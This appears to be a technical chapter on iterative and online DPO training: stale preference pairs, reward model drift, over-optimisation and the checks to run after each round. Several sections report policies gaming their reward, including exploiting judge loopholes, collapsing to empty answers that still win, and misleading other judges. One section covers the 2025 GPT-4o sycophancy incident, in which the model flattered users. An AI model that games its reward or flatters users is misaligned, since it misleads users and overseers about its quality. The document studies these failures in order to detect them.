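Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −50 under the trained policy and −54 under the reference model, and answer B has −45 and −46. B is more likely, but training raised A's log-probability by 4 and B's by only 1. With β at 0.1, A gets a reward of 0.4 and B gets 0.1, so A becomes the chosen answer.

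In each round, DICE samples 16 answers per prompt and pairs the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. Long answers tended to get higher rewards, so the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty per character from the reward and adjusted it until the chosen and rejected answers had about the same average length. They also mixed in pairs from the original preference data. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 scores after two rounds.

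| Further training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Original preference pairs again | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Own answers, with the model prompted to score them | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

The gains were 8.0 points for Zephyr and 9.4 for Llama 3. The length penalty was important. In one round with Zephyr and no original pairs in the mix, the score was 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. On the 500 Zephyr pairs, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 70% of the time, more often than either reward model did.

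DICE gets its preferences from a stronger model's labels, which were used in the first round of DPO. It applies these preferences to new answers but adds no new judgments about which answers are better. That may be why Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds, a limit they say other self-training methods share.

A model that judges its own answers can also reinforce its own errors. Suppose a policy gives the wrong date for an event 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. In 42% of pairs, one answer will have the right date and the other the wrong one. A better-informed judge would choose the right date in those pairs, and the policy would learn from them. If the policy were the judge, it would probably choose the wrong date more often than not, because it would rely on the same knowledge that produced the error, and DPO would make the error more common.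 Judging each pair in both orders or taking more votes wouldn't reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues' mixture of old and new pairs limits this drift, and equal parts worked best in the Zephyr tests. However, the old pairs help only with errors they cover.

Some methods that appear to need no stronger model still use one. In *SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025), the policy rewrites its own answers, and the rewritten version becomes the chosen one. But the policy first learned to make such improvements from examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the method scored up to 16 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0.

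Written principles can help when the model knows enough to apply a rule but doesn't do so consistently. A developer can ask it which of two answers better follows a rule such as "do not flatter the user", and train on its choices. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a reward model on choices a model made using principles. Principles let people inspect the criteria, but they can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

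When answers can be checked, the checks can correct the model's errors. A test suite can show that a program fails, and a known solution can show that a mathematical answer is wrong, regardless of the policy's own judgment. These checks cover only some tasks, and a program can pass weak tests for the wrong reasons. For other tasks, developers still need human raters, with AI help where it proves reliable.

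## Replacing pairs as the model changes

Every training step moves the policy a little further from the version that generated its preference pairs. A developer can sample and label new pairs, or keep the old ones and give less weight to those the policy is now unlikely to generate. If the policy has barely moved, the old pairs may still be good enough.

### How to tell when pairs are too old

KL divergence is the most direct measure of drift. To estimate it, a developer samples answers from the current policy, calculates each answer's log-probability under that policy minus its log-probability under the version that generated the pairs, and averages the differences. If the average difference is 0.05 per token and the answers are 200 tokens long, the KL divergence is 10. For comparison, Song and colleagues' summarisation runs ended at 49 and 69.

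Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that for much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted. Doubling the gain in reward therefore quadrupled the divergence. Some reinforcement learning systems only count updates. *DORA* (2026), for example, limits how many versions old a sample can be. A count is easy to keep, but it doesn't measure how far each update moved the policy.

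Measuring the probability that the current policy gives to stored answers takes less compute than methods that need new samples. It also shows which pairs have become unlikely. The developer should measure this probability on pairs kept out of training, because DPO directly changes the probabilities of the answers it trains on and often lowers them for both answers in a pair.

The win rate of fresh samples measures whether the stored answers are still good enough to learn from. For each prompt, the labeller compares a new answer from the policy with the stored chosen answer. If the new answers win 70% of the time, most of the stored ones are worse than what the policy now produces, although the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers may still help. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 6 points.

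These measures can give different results. For example, a policy that has started to write everything as a list has changed a lot without improving, and its old pairs contain few comparisons between lists.

The age at which pairs become harmful varies widely. *GAC* (2026) tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a group of answers to each prompt, on reasoning problems. When samples were 16 steps old, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with existing correction methods scored 4 to 5 points lower than one trained on fresh samples. At 32 steps, GRPO without correction collapsed. But in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which trained models to predict their own behaviour, the model's answers had barely changed after about 250 steps. Refreshing the labels added 25 to 60% to the training time and did not help. When the measures are unclear, a developer can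 start two short runs from the current policy, one on stored pairs and one on fresh pairs, and compare the results.

### One batch, a few rounds or every step

Suppose a developer has 20,000 prompts and wants to train on 80,000 pairs, counting repeats. The table uses the labelling prices from earlier sections: $0.0025 for a self-hosted judge, $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro and $2.10 for a person comparing long answers.

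| Schedule | Answers sampled | Labels | Self-hosted judge | GPT-5.2 Pro | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch, used four times | 40,000 | 20,000 | $50 | $7,200 | $42,000 |
| Four rounds, each pair used once | 160,000 | 80,000 | $200 | $28,800 | $168,000 |
| New pairs at every step | 160,000 | 80,000 | $200 | $28,800 | $168,000 |

At 500 tokens an answer, the single batch takes 20 million tokens to write and the other two schedules take 80 million. Sampling eight answers per prompt instead of two would quadruple those figures.

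Sampling in rounds and sampling at every step cost the same here because both use each pair once, but they differ in how long training has to wait for labels. With 64 pairs per step, the run has 1,250 steps. If 64 people labelled in parallel, taking 419 seconds each, labelling alone would take about 145 hours, and the hardware would be idle throughout. Sampling at every step therefore needs an automatic labeller. A developer with a fixed budget for human labels can split the original 20,000 into four rounds of 5,000 at no extra labelling cost.

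Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues compared these schedules at Meta in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers. An automatic checker labelled the mathematics answers, and the same reward model labelled the chat answers under every schedule. GPT-4o judged the answers on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

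| Answers come from | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 21.3% | 27.8 |
| The starting model (one batch) | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| A copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| A copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| A copy updated every 5 steps | – | 60.7% | 49.8 |
| The current policy, at every step | 58.7% | 60.1% | 50.4 |
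| The current policy, trained with GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% | 54.3 |

Updating the pairs during training worked much better than using a single batch, but updating them at every step was hardly better than updating them occasionally. ArenaHard scores seem to be higher with fresher answers, but that pattern disappeared when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) suggests that iterative DPO usually beats offline DPO partly because only iterative DPO has a separate preference model. That can't explain Meta's results, because both methods used the same labeller. Repeated training on the same pairs may explain some of the gap in chat. There were only 1,000 chat prompts, so the 1,500-step single-batch run could go through the same pairs about 47 times, although the researchers kept the best checkpoint.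 Updating every 100 steps was unstable on this small set.

Occasional updates also make better use of hardware. Between updates, separate machines can write answers for many steps in parallel.

Published recipes range from one batch of pairs for LLM-jp-4 to new pairs at every step for Ministral 3. Llama 3 used six rounds. *DRIFT* (2025), which learns from users' complaints, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for two rounds, with one pass through each round's new pairs.

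### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons in rounds before DPO existed. Raters chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two answers at each turn. About once a week, the team trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, trained a new policy against it, and gave that policy to the raters. The team kept several versions in use at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied.

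This produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons in about five weeks. The team already had 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from a version that usually wrote 16 answers and showed the one that an earlier reward model scored highest.

To measure the benefit, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and the same number of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other used about 15,000 each from the initial model, the best-of-16 version, and the weekly updates. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, so the improvement didn't come from having more data. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of updating the policy, because the best-of-16 comparisons could also have contributed. The researchers also suspect that their raters improved over the project.

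The final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on pairs from the initial model, 70% on best-of-16 pairs and 67% on pairs from the weekly policies. It had trained on all three kinds, so the researchers inferred from the decline that better answers are harder to tell apart. Later rounds may therefore need more labels per prompt to reach the same accuracy.

### Where every-step DPO meets reinforcement learning

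When DPO samples and labels new pairs at every step, it does almost the same thing as reinforcement learning against the same labeller. Let g(answer) be the change to the model's weights that makes an answer more likely. For one pair, a DPO update is proportional to

β × σ(−margin) × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)]

GRPO gives each answer its score minus the group's average. With two answers that score 1 and 0, these values are 0.5 and −0.5, so the update is

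0.5 × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)]

If the reference model is a copy of the current policy, the DPO margin is zero and σ(0) is 0.5. The two updates then point in the same direction and differ only by the factor β.

GRPO and DPO differ in other cases. In Meta's version of GRPO, scores of 9 and 1 push the policy eight times as hard as scores of 9 and 8, while DPO uses only which answer scored higher. With a fixed reference model, DPO also pushes less as the policy comes to favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly than the reference does. GRPO trains on every answer in the group, whereas DPO trains on two and needs less memory.

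In Meta's experiments, DPO beat GRPO by 5 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 4 on ArenaHard, and the two were almost equal in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, so that DPO used the whole group, and saw no substantial change. They tested only one starting model, but for that model the choice of algorithm mattered less than having fresh answers.

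Both methods also made the policy's mathematics answers much less varied, which leaves fewer useful pairs for later rounds.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably beat single-batch DPO, even though it always trains on fresh answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compared DPO on stored pairs with PPO using a reward model trained on the same pairs. On summaries, a 1-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 44% with DPO and 63% with PPO, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model had 65% with DPO and 47% with PPO.

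### Weighting old pairs instead of replacing them

Importance weighting is a statistical method for making old samples stand in for new ones. It multiplies each stored answer's influence by

π_now(answer) / π_then(answer)

and a pair's weight is the product of the weights of its two answers. In the toy example, the policy moved from 60% A, 39% B and 1% C to 8% A, 90% B and 2% C. A pair of A and B gets a weight of 0.31, and a pair of B and C gets 4.6. Pairs of B and C then make up a fifth of the total weight, exactly their share among fresh pairs. But they are still fewer than one in fifty of the stored pairs, so a few wrong labels among them now do much more damage.

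The raw weights become unusable with real answers. If the average log-probability per token of a 200-token answer falls by 0.05, its total log-probability falls by 10, and its weight is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. If the other answer's log-probability falls by the same amount, the pair's weight is about two in a billion. An answer that lost only 0.02 per token would have a weight of about 0.018, 400 times the first answer's, so a few answers can determine the whole update.

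Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, use effective sample size to detect this problem in reinforcement learning. The standard formula is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one of 100 samples has a weight of 10 and the rest have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 4. Huang and colleagues found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts unstable updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, which kept training stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

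Weighted preference optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids extreme weights by averaging over tokens. It exponentiates the average log-probability per token under the current policy, so a drop of 0.05 per token multiplies the weight by 0.95 instead of 0.00005. The policy is less certain on some prompts than on others, which would give even its own fresh answers low weights on those prompts. WPO therefore divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that average is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and the three tokens count as 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22.

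Trained on UltraFeedback pairs, Mistral 7B scored 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with WPO and 20.6% with DPO, while Llama 3 8B scored 33.8% with WPO and 28.2% with DPO. Including the policy's own answers in the data helped far more than switching to WPO. It raised DPO's scores to 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama, and WPO added another 4.1 and 1.6 points.

WPO uses only the current probability, without dividing by the old one. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this adjustment is correct only if the source model was equally likely to write every answer. In the toy example, WPO's unnormalised weights would reduce the share of B and C pairs from 1.6% to 0.4%, when it should rise to 20%. WPO's practical advantage is that it works when the source model's probabilities for the stored answers are unknown.

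*ReSPO* (2026) explains that averaging over tokens also wrongly removes the effect of an answer's length on its weight. If the log-probabilities of a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer have both fallen by an average of 0.01 per token, both answers get a weight of 0.99, but their true weights are 0.37 and 0.00005.

Clipping is another way to control the weights, and developers often combine it with averaging. With a cap of 1.2, a token that has become three times as likely counts 1.2 times instead of 3. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes several versions for reinforcement learning: CISPO clips the ratio for each token, GSPO clips the average over the answer, and M2PO leaves out the tokens with the most extreme ratios. These methods make updates steadier but add some bias. They also can't add comparisons missing from the old pairs, so a policy that has begun to make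 a new kind of mistake needs new pairs.

### Whether to reset the reference model

At the start of a new round, a developer can keep the original SFT model as the reference or replace it with the latest policy. Replacing it resets every margin to zero. If the policy had reached a margin of 2.5 on one kind of pair, the weight of those pairs would be 0.08 with the old reference but would return to 0.5 with the new one.

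Resetting the reference also loosens the limit on how far the model can move in total. The best policy for one round multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(r/β). If the scores stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, three rounds with resets multiply the original probabilities by e^(3r/β). This is the same as one round with β a third as large, so three rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β ≈ 0.033.

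The evidence mostly favours resetting the reference. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, moving the reference to the latest policy raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% without changing the reward model. In Meta's every-step mathematics runs, answer length collapsed and reward was lower when the reference stayed fixed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also cites a study in which a changing reference gave better results than a fixed one. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes updating the reference during training, either by replacing it every so many steps or by blending a little of the current policy into it at each step.

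Resetting the reference model risks making the last round's errors part of the new baseline. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that wrong labels can accumulate over rounds this way, and builds each new reference from a mixture of past policies to limit this accumulation. A developer who resets should still track the KL divergence from the original SFT model, because the loss no longer restrains it.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model in each round is a stronger precaution. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that this was the most robust choice but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover if they had learned to exploit the reward model early on.

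### Whether to keep old pairs

Whether to keep old pairs depends on what they are used to train. They are worth keeping for a reward model. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a larger reward model instead of human raters to label responses to 1,000 prompts per round. Training each new reward model on all the pairs so far worked much better than using only the latest pairs or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. It also took more computation, because the four reward models trained on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total instead of 4,000. Most methods improved little after the third round.

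A reward model must still give bad answers low scores after the policy stops writing them, or the policy could return to them without a penalty. Old pairs are less useful in DPO, because they train the policy directly and each one takes the place of a new pair. Even so, Chen and colleagues' self-labelling method worked best with equal parts of old and new pairs, where a stronger model had labelled the old ones. Old pairs are therefore most useful in DPO when their labels are more reliable than those of the new pairs, and the measures of drift can show which old pairs to drop first.

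### When the reward model falls behind

New pairs don't help if the labeller can no longer judge them. Suppose a reward model was trained on answers of 50 to 150 words, among which the longer ones were usually better. If the policy now writes 400-word answers, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer makes the answers better. Ackermann and colleagues show that collecting more labels on the early answers may not fix this, because a reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly approximates them differently depending on which answers it trains on.

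In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs, kept it fixed, and tested it on new pairs as the policy changed. They used artificial tasks with known correct scores, such as fitting as many words from a list as possible into a short text. On most tasks the reward model's accuracy fell, at times to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Their method, D2PO, alternates between two kinds of labels:

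1. Sample pairs from the current policy, label them with the reward model, and train the policy on them with DPO.
2. At intervals, send a small number of recent pairs to a trusted labeller, usually those on which the reward model is least certain.
3. Train both the reward model and the policy on the trusted labels, then continue.

With 1,600 trusted labels at the start and 1,000 to 4,000 more during training, the reward model's accuracy stayed well above chance and sometimes improved. On the word-list task, D2PO needed about 100 new trusted labels to reach the reward that a policy trained only on trusted labels reached with 300. It showed no clear advantage in mathematics.

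The results for realistic chat are weaker. With 500 labels from GPT-4, which cost $60, D2PO reached a higher reward than the alternatives. It scored 8.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.4% for training on the GPT-4 labels alone. But when another reward model supplied the trusted labels, D2PO scored 6.3%, while training on those labels alone scored 10.4%. Singhal and colleagues saw no consistent pattern and suggest that their rewards don't match what AlpacaEval measures.

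Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the reward model without new labels by retraining it on the old pairs with importance weights. Resetting the reference model alone gave a win rate of 67.5%. Adding the weighted retraining raised it to 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two, a gain of only 1 to 4 points. To keep the weights stable, they raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of two in a billion into 0.98. Almost all the pairs therefore counted about equally, so it is hard to say how much of that gain came from the weighting.

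Other methods update the reward model with fewer resources. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model's scoring layer, so the scores adapt without full retraining. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model on the policy's own samples during the run. Such updates can adapt a reward model to new styles of answer, but without new labels they add no outside information about mistakes it has never learned to recognise.

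Some labellers stay reliable as the model changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and compared it with an answer key on 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the policy did not learn to exploit it. This is encouraging for short runs on questions with definite answers, but open-ended chat gives a policy more ways to raise the judge's score without improving.

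A reward model's accuracy can fall because the model is out of date or because, as Anthropic found, better answers are harder to compare. To separate the two causes, a developer can get trusted labels for a few hundred fresh pairs, update a copy of the reward model on half of them, and test both versions on the other half. If the updated copy does clearly better, the original is out of date. If both do equally badly, the answers in each pair may be close in quality, or the developer may need more labels to improve the reward model.

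## Checking whether a round of training helped

After a round of training, the labeller usually prefers the new policy's answers because the policy was just trained on that labeller's preferences, so this is only weak evidence that the answers improved. Before sampling the next round's pairs, a developer should also check qualities that the labeller may have missed or overrated.

### What to check after each round

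Each check compares the new policy with the one that started the round, using prompts kept out of training.

| Check | Fault it can reveal | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate under a judge that labelled none of the pairs | The policy has learned the labeller's quirks | Read the answers on which the two judges disagree, then correct the labeller |
| Blind human comparisons | Faults that both judges miss | Relabel some pairs by hand, and drop the round if people see no gain |
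| Ability benchmarks | Lost knowledge or reasoning skill | Return to an earlier checkpoint, raise β or add pairs on the lost skill |
| Answer length | Padding, or answers that shrink to nothing | Balance the lengths within pairs |
| Variety among samples | A policy that repeats itself, so the next round has little to compare | Train for fewer steps or restart from an earlier policy |
| Flattery test | Giving in to users who are wrong | Add pairs whose chosen answer keeps to a correct claim |
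| False-confidence test | Wrong answers that sound certain | Give the labeller sources or reference answers |

The second judge should come from a different model family than the labeller and the policy. With 500 prompts, its win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the labeller prefers the new policy 70% of the time and the second judge only 52%, most of the apparent gain probably reflects the labeller's own preferences. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that some policies trained against one judge also misled judges that had no part in the training.

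Human raters can catch some of these cases. At $2.10 per comparison, 200 comparisons cost $420 and give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Raters shouldn't know which policy wrote which answer, and they need sources and enough time, because a trained model can mislead people too. The prompts should cover the full range of the model's intended uses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories its developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

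To measure variety, a developer can sample eight answers to each of 100 prompts and count how many differ in substance. Less variety is fine when a question has one right answer, but it can make a model look more capable than it is. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter judge supplying the reward. After 50 training steps, the accuracy of their random samples had risen by 13 and 23 points, but their accuracy when they always took the most likely token had hardly changed. The random samples had mostly become more like the answers the models already favoured.

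To check for flattery, a developer can repeat the test of false objections that Blank and colleagues ran on Olmo 3. The test should also include cases in which the user is right, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer will pass. To check for false confidence, a developer can have the model state how certain it is of each answer. About nine in ten of the answers it rates as 90% certain should be correct. Judges can miss confident errors. In one of Wang's runs, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a fluent solution that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

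### High win rates from weaker models

Oh and colleagues showed why win rate shouldn't be the only check. They ran online DPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labellers included a small, older reward model based on DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork reward model, a safety model called Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5. The labeller in each run also measured the policy's win rate against the SFT model. Seven standard benchmarks, which didn't involve the labeller, tested general ability.

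They also compared random pairs with active selection, which picks the prompts the policy is least certain about and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit DPO reward. The table shows averages over three runs for the harmlessness data.

| Labeller | Model | Win rate, random | Benchmark change, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7% | −11.5 | 96.5% | −0.9 |
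| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | −5.3 | 96.7% | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9% | −12.4 | 97.4% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | +0.1 | 78.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | +0.5 | 66.4% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | +0.3 | 65.1% | +0.8 |

Oh and colleagues report that with DeBERTa, win rates often passed 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The averages fit this pattern less well. Qwen3 is the clearest case, with a win rate of 98% and a loss of about 5 points that varied little between runs. The models that lost more than 10 points on average had average win rates of 74% and 79%, and their results varied enormously between runs. Llama's figures would fit two runs with win rates near 96% and one near 29%, which would mean that one policy had collapsed so badly that even DeBERTa gave it low scores.

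A collapse doesn't always lower the win rate. In a run with Gemma and Beaver, answers averaged 206 characters at the start, 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 answers in the sample were empty, and the win rate was above 70%. An empty answer can't be harmful, which may explain why a safety model scored it highly. Tracking the average answer length would have revealed the problem by step 100, when it had halved.

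A stronger labeller reduced the danger but didn't remove it. With GPT-5 labellers, average benchmark changes stayed between −0.1 and +1.2 points, although the lower learning rate used for the 7-billion-parameter model may also have helped. With Skywork on general instructions, all three smaller models lost 9 to 10 points on average with random pairs, and results again varied widely between runs. One run per setting would often have missed these failures, so a developer should repeat an important round with a different random seed.

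Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy, against 9 seconds for random pairs. It gave the higher average win rate in only 10 of the 27 settings, and in none of the six with a GPT-5 labeller. It did prevent some collapses in Gemma, the most fragile model. On the harmlessness data, Gemma lost 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa when the pairs were random, but almost nothing with active selection. But the protection was unreliable: with Skywork on general instructions, Gemma lost over 9 points under either method, and with DeBERTa on the same data, Llama lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. Testing checkpoints and stopping early is a precaution that takes less compute.

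### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem, known as over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

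If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning, and d × (α − βd) for picking the best of n samples. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and this β is unrelated to the one in DPO. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, reinforcement learning reaches its best result at a KL divergence of 55, with a gain of 1.48. At a divergence of 150 the gain is down to 1.21, and at 403 it is gone.

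Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It didn't improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on stored pairs of Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each loss. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. Runs with a small β, which lets the policy move far from the starting model, often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting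 for length didn't fix the problem, so the policies were overdoing something besides length.

As in Tang and colleagues' tests, accuracy at picking the chosen answer was a poor guide to the quality of a model's own answers. The training loss was no better. Developers therefore can't use training curves in place of the checks above, and should save several checkpoints within each round.

Later work adds the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

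√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. By this formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only 12% if the data is the limit. Increasing K without more data eventually brings no further gain. Aouad and colleagues tested the law by selecting and reweighting samples from a fixed model, so it may not hold for a policy in training or for pairs collected along the way.

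True quality doesn't always rise before it falls. Wang's judges saw no reference answers, and average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points with any of the 12 combinations of judge and policy. With one combination, the judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no clear gain.

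### Why fresh samples don't remove the problem

Fresh pairs show the labeller what the policy writes now. If the labeller recognises a new fault and rejects the answers that contain it, the fault becomes rarer, but if the labeller prefers those answers, training on fresh pairs makes the fault more common.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have a fault that leads the labeller to rate them too highly. Among 20,000 pairs, about 400 will have one answer with the fault and one without. That number stays fixed in a stored dataset, but with fresh sampling, training on those pairs makes the fault more common. Once 10% of answers have it, about 3,600 of the next 20,000 pairs contain the same comparison, and the labeller prefers the faulty answer in most of them. This can happen without any planning by the policy, because random sampling produces the fault and training reinforces it.

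Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested which fault a policy exploits first. For each fault, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote worthless answers of that kind by how often the judge accepted them. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, a fault found in 2% of them and accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step, while one found in 0.5% and accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about once. In all 12 main runs where a policy exploited a fault, the first fault exploited had the highest product, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

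These runs used GRPO, and Lyu and colleagues had taught the starting policies the faults because they were otherwise too rare to take hold. The same reasoning should apply to online DPO, with the acceptance rate replaced by how often the labeller prefers faulty answers. A developer can estimate both numbers before a round and correct the fault with the highest product first.

New labels help more when they come from a better source than the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what should happen if a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, true quality rises by

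β × d × log k

In the illustration above, four rounds would add 2.05 at the old peak. The formula still has a peak, but at four times the old value of d. The extra rounds don't change the part of the error that α captures, such as random noise in the reward model's scores. The calculation also leaves out labellers' errors, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

Wolf and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their four-round experiment. The gap between the reward model and the simulated human labels narrowed with each round, but some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried. Some policies failed to recover, which they attribute to a loss of variety, so checks should start early, while an undamaged policy is still available.

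### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

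Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a release even when other results are good.

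The episode is only indirect evidence about preference pairs, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer and OpenAI used these ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say that pairwise labels caused the flattery, or whether the main signal that restrained it came from comparisons. OpenAI does list side-by-side preferences among the measures it uses in trials with users. People comparing two answers can also favour the more agreeable one, so a model with a good win rate, even among real users, still needs a flattery test.

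### A worked decision

The figures in this table are invented. A developer has trained a model for two rounds, using a prompted judge as the labeller. Each win rate compares a policy with the one before it.

| Check | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, labeller | – | 64% | 71% |
| Win rate, second judge (500 prompts) | – | 59% | 52% |
| Win rate, blind human raters (200 prompts) | – | 58% | 47% |
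| Average benchmark score | 61.8 | 61.5 | 58.9 |
| Average length in words | 240 | 262 | 415 |
| Distinct answers among eight samples | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Gives in to a false objection | 14% | 15% | 31% |
| Wrong answers stated without doubt | 38% | 37% | 55% |

The developer should keep round 1. The second judge and the human raters both prefer the new policy by more than the margin of error, though the human raters only barely. The loss of 0.3 points on the benchmarks is small enough to be noise. Answers are 9% longer and slightly less varied, which is worth watching but doesn't justify giving up an improvement that human raters noticed.

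The developer should reject round 2. Although it has the better score from the labeller, the second judge's 52% and the raters' 47% are both consistent with no improvement. The policy also lost 2.6 benchmark points, its answers grew by 58%, and it now gives in to false objections about twice as often.

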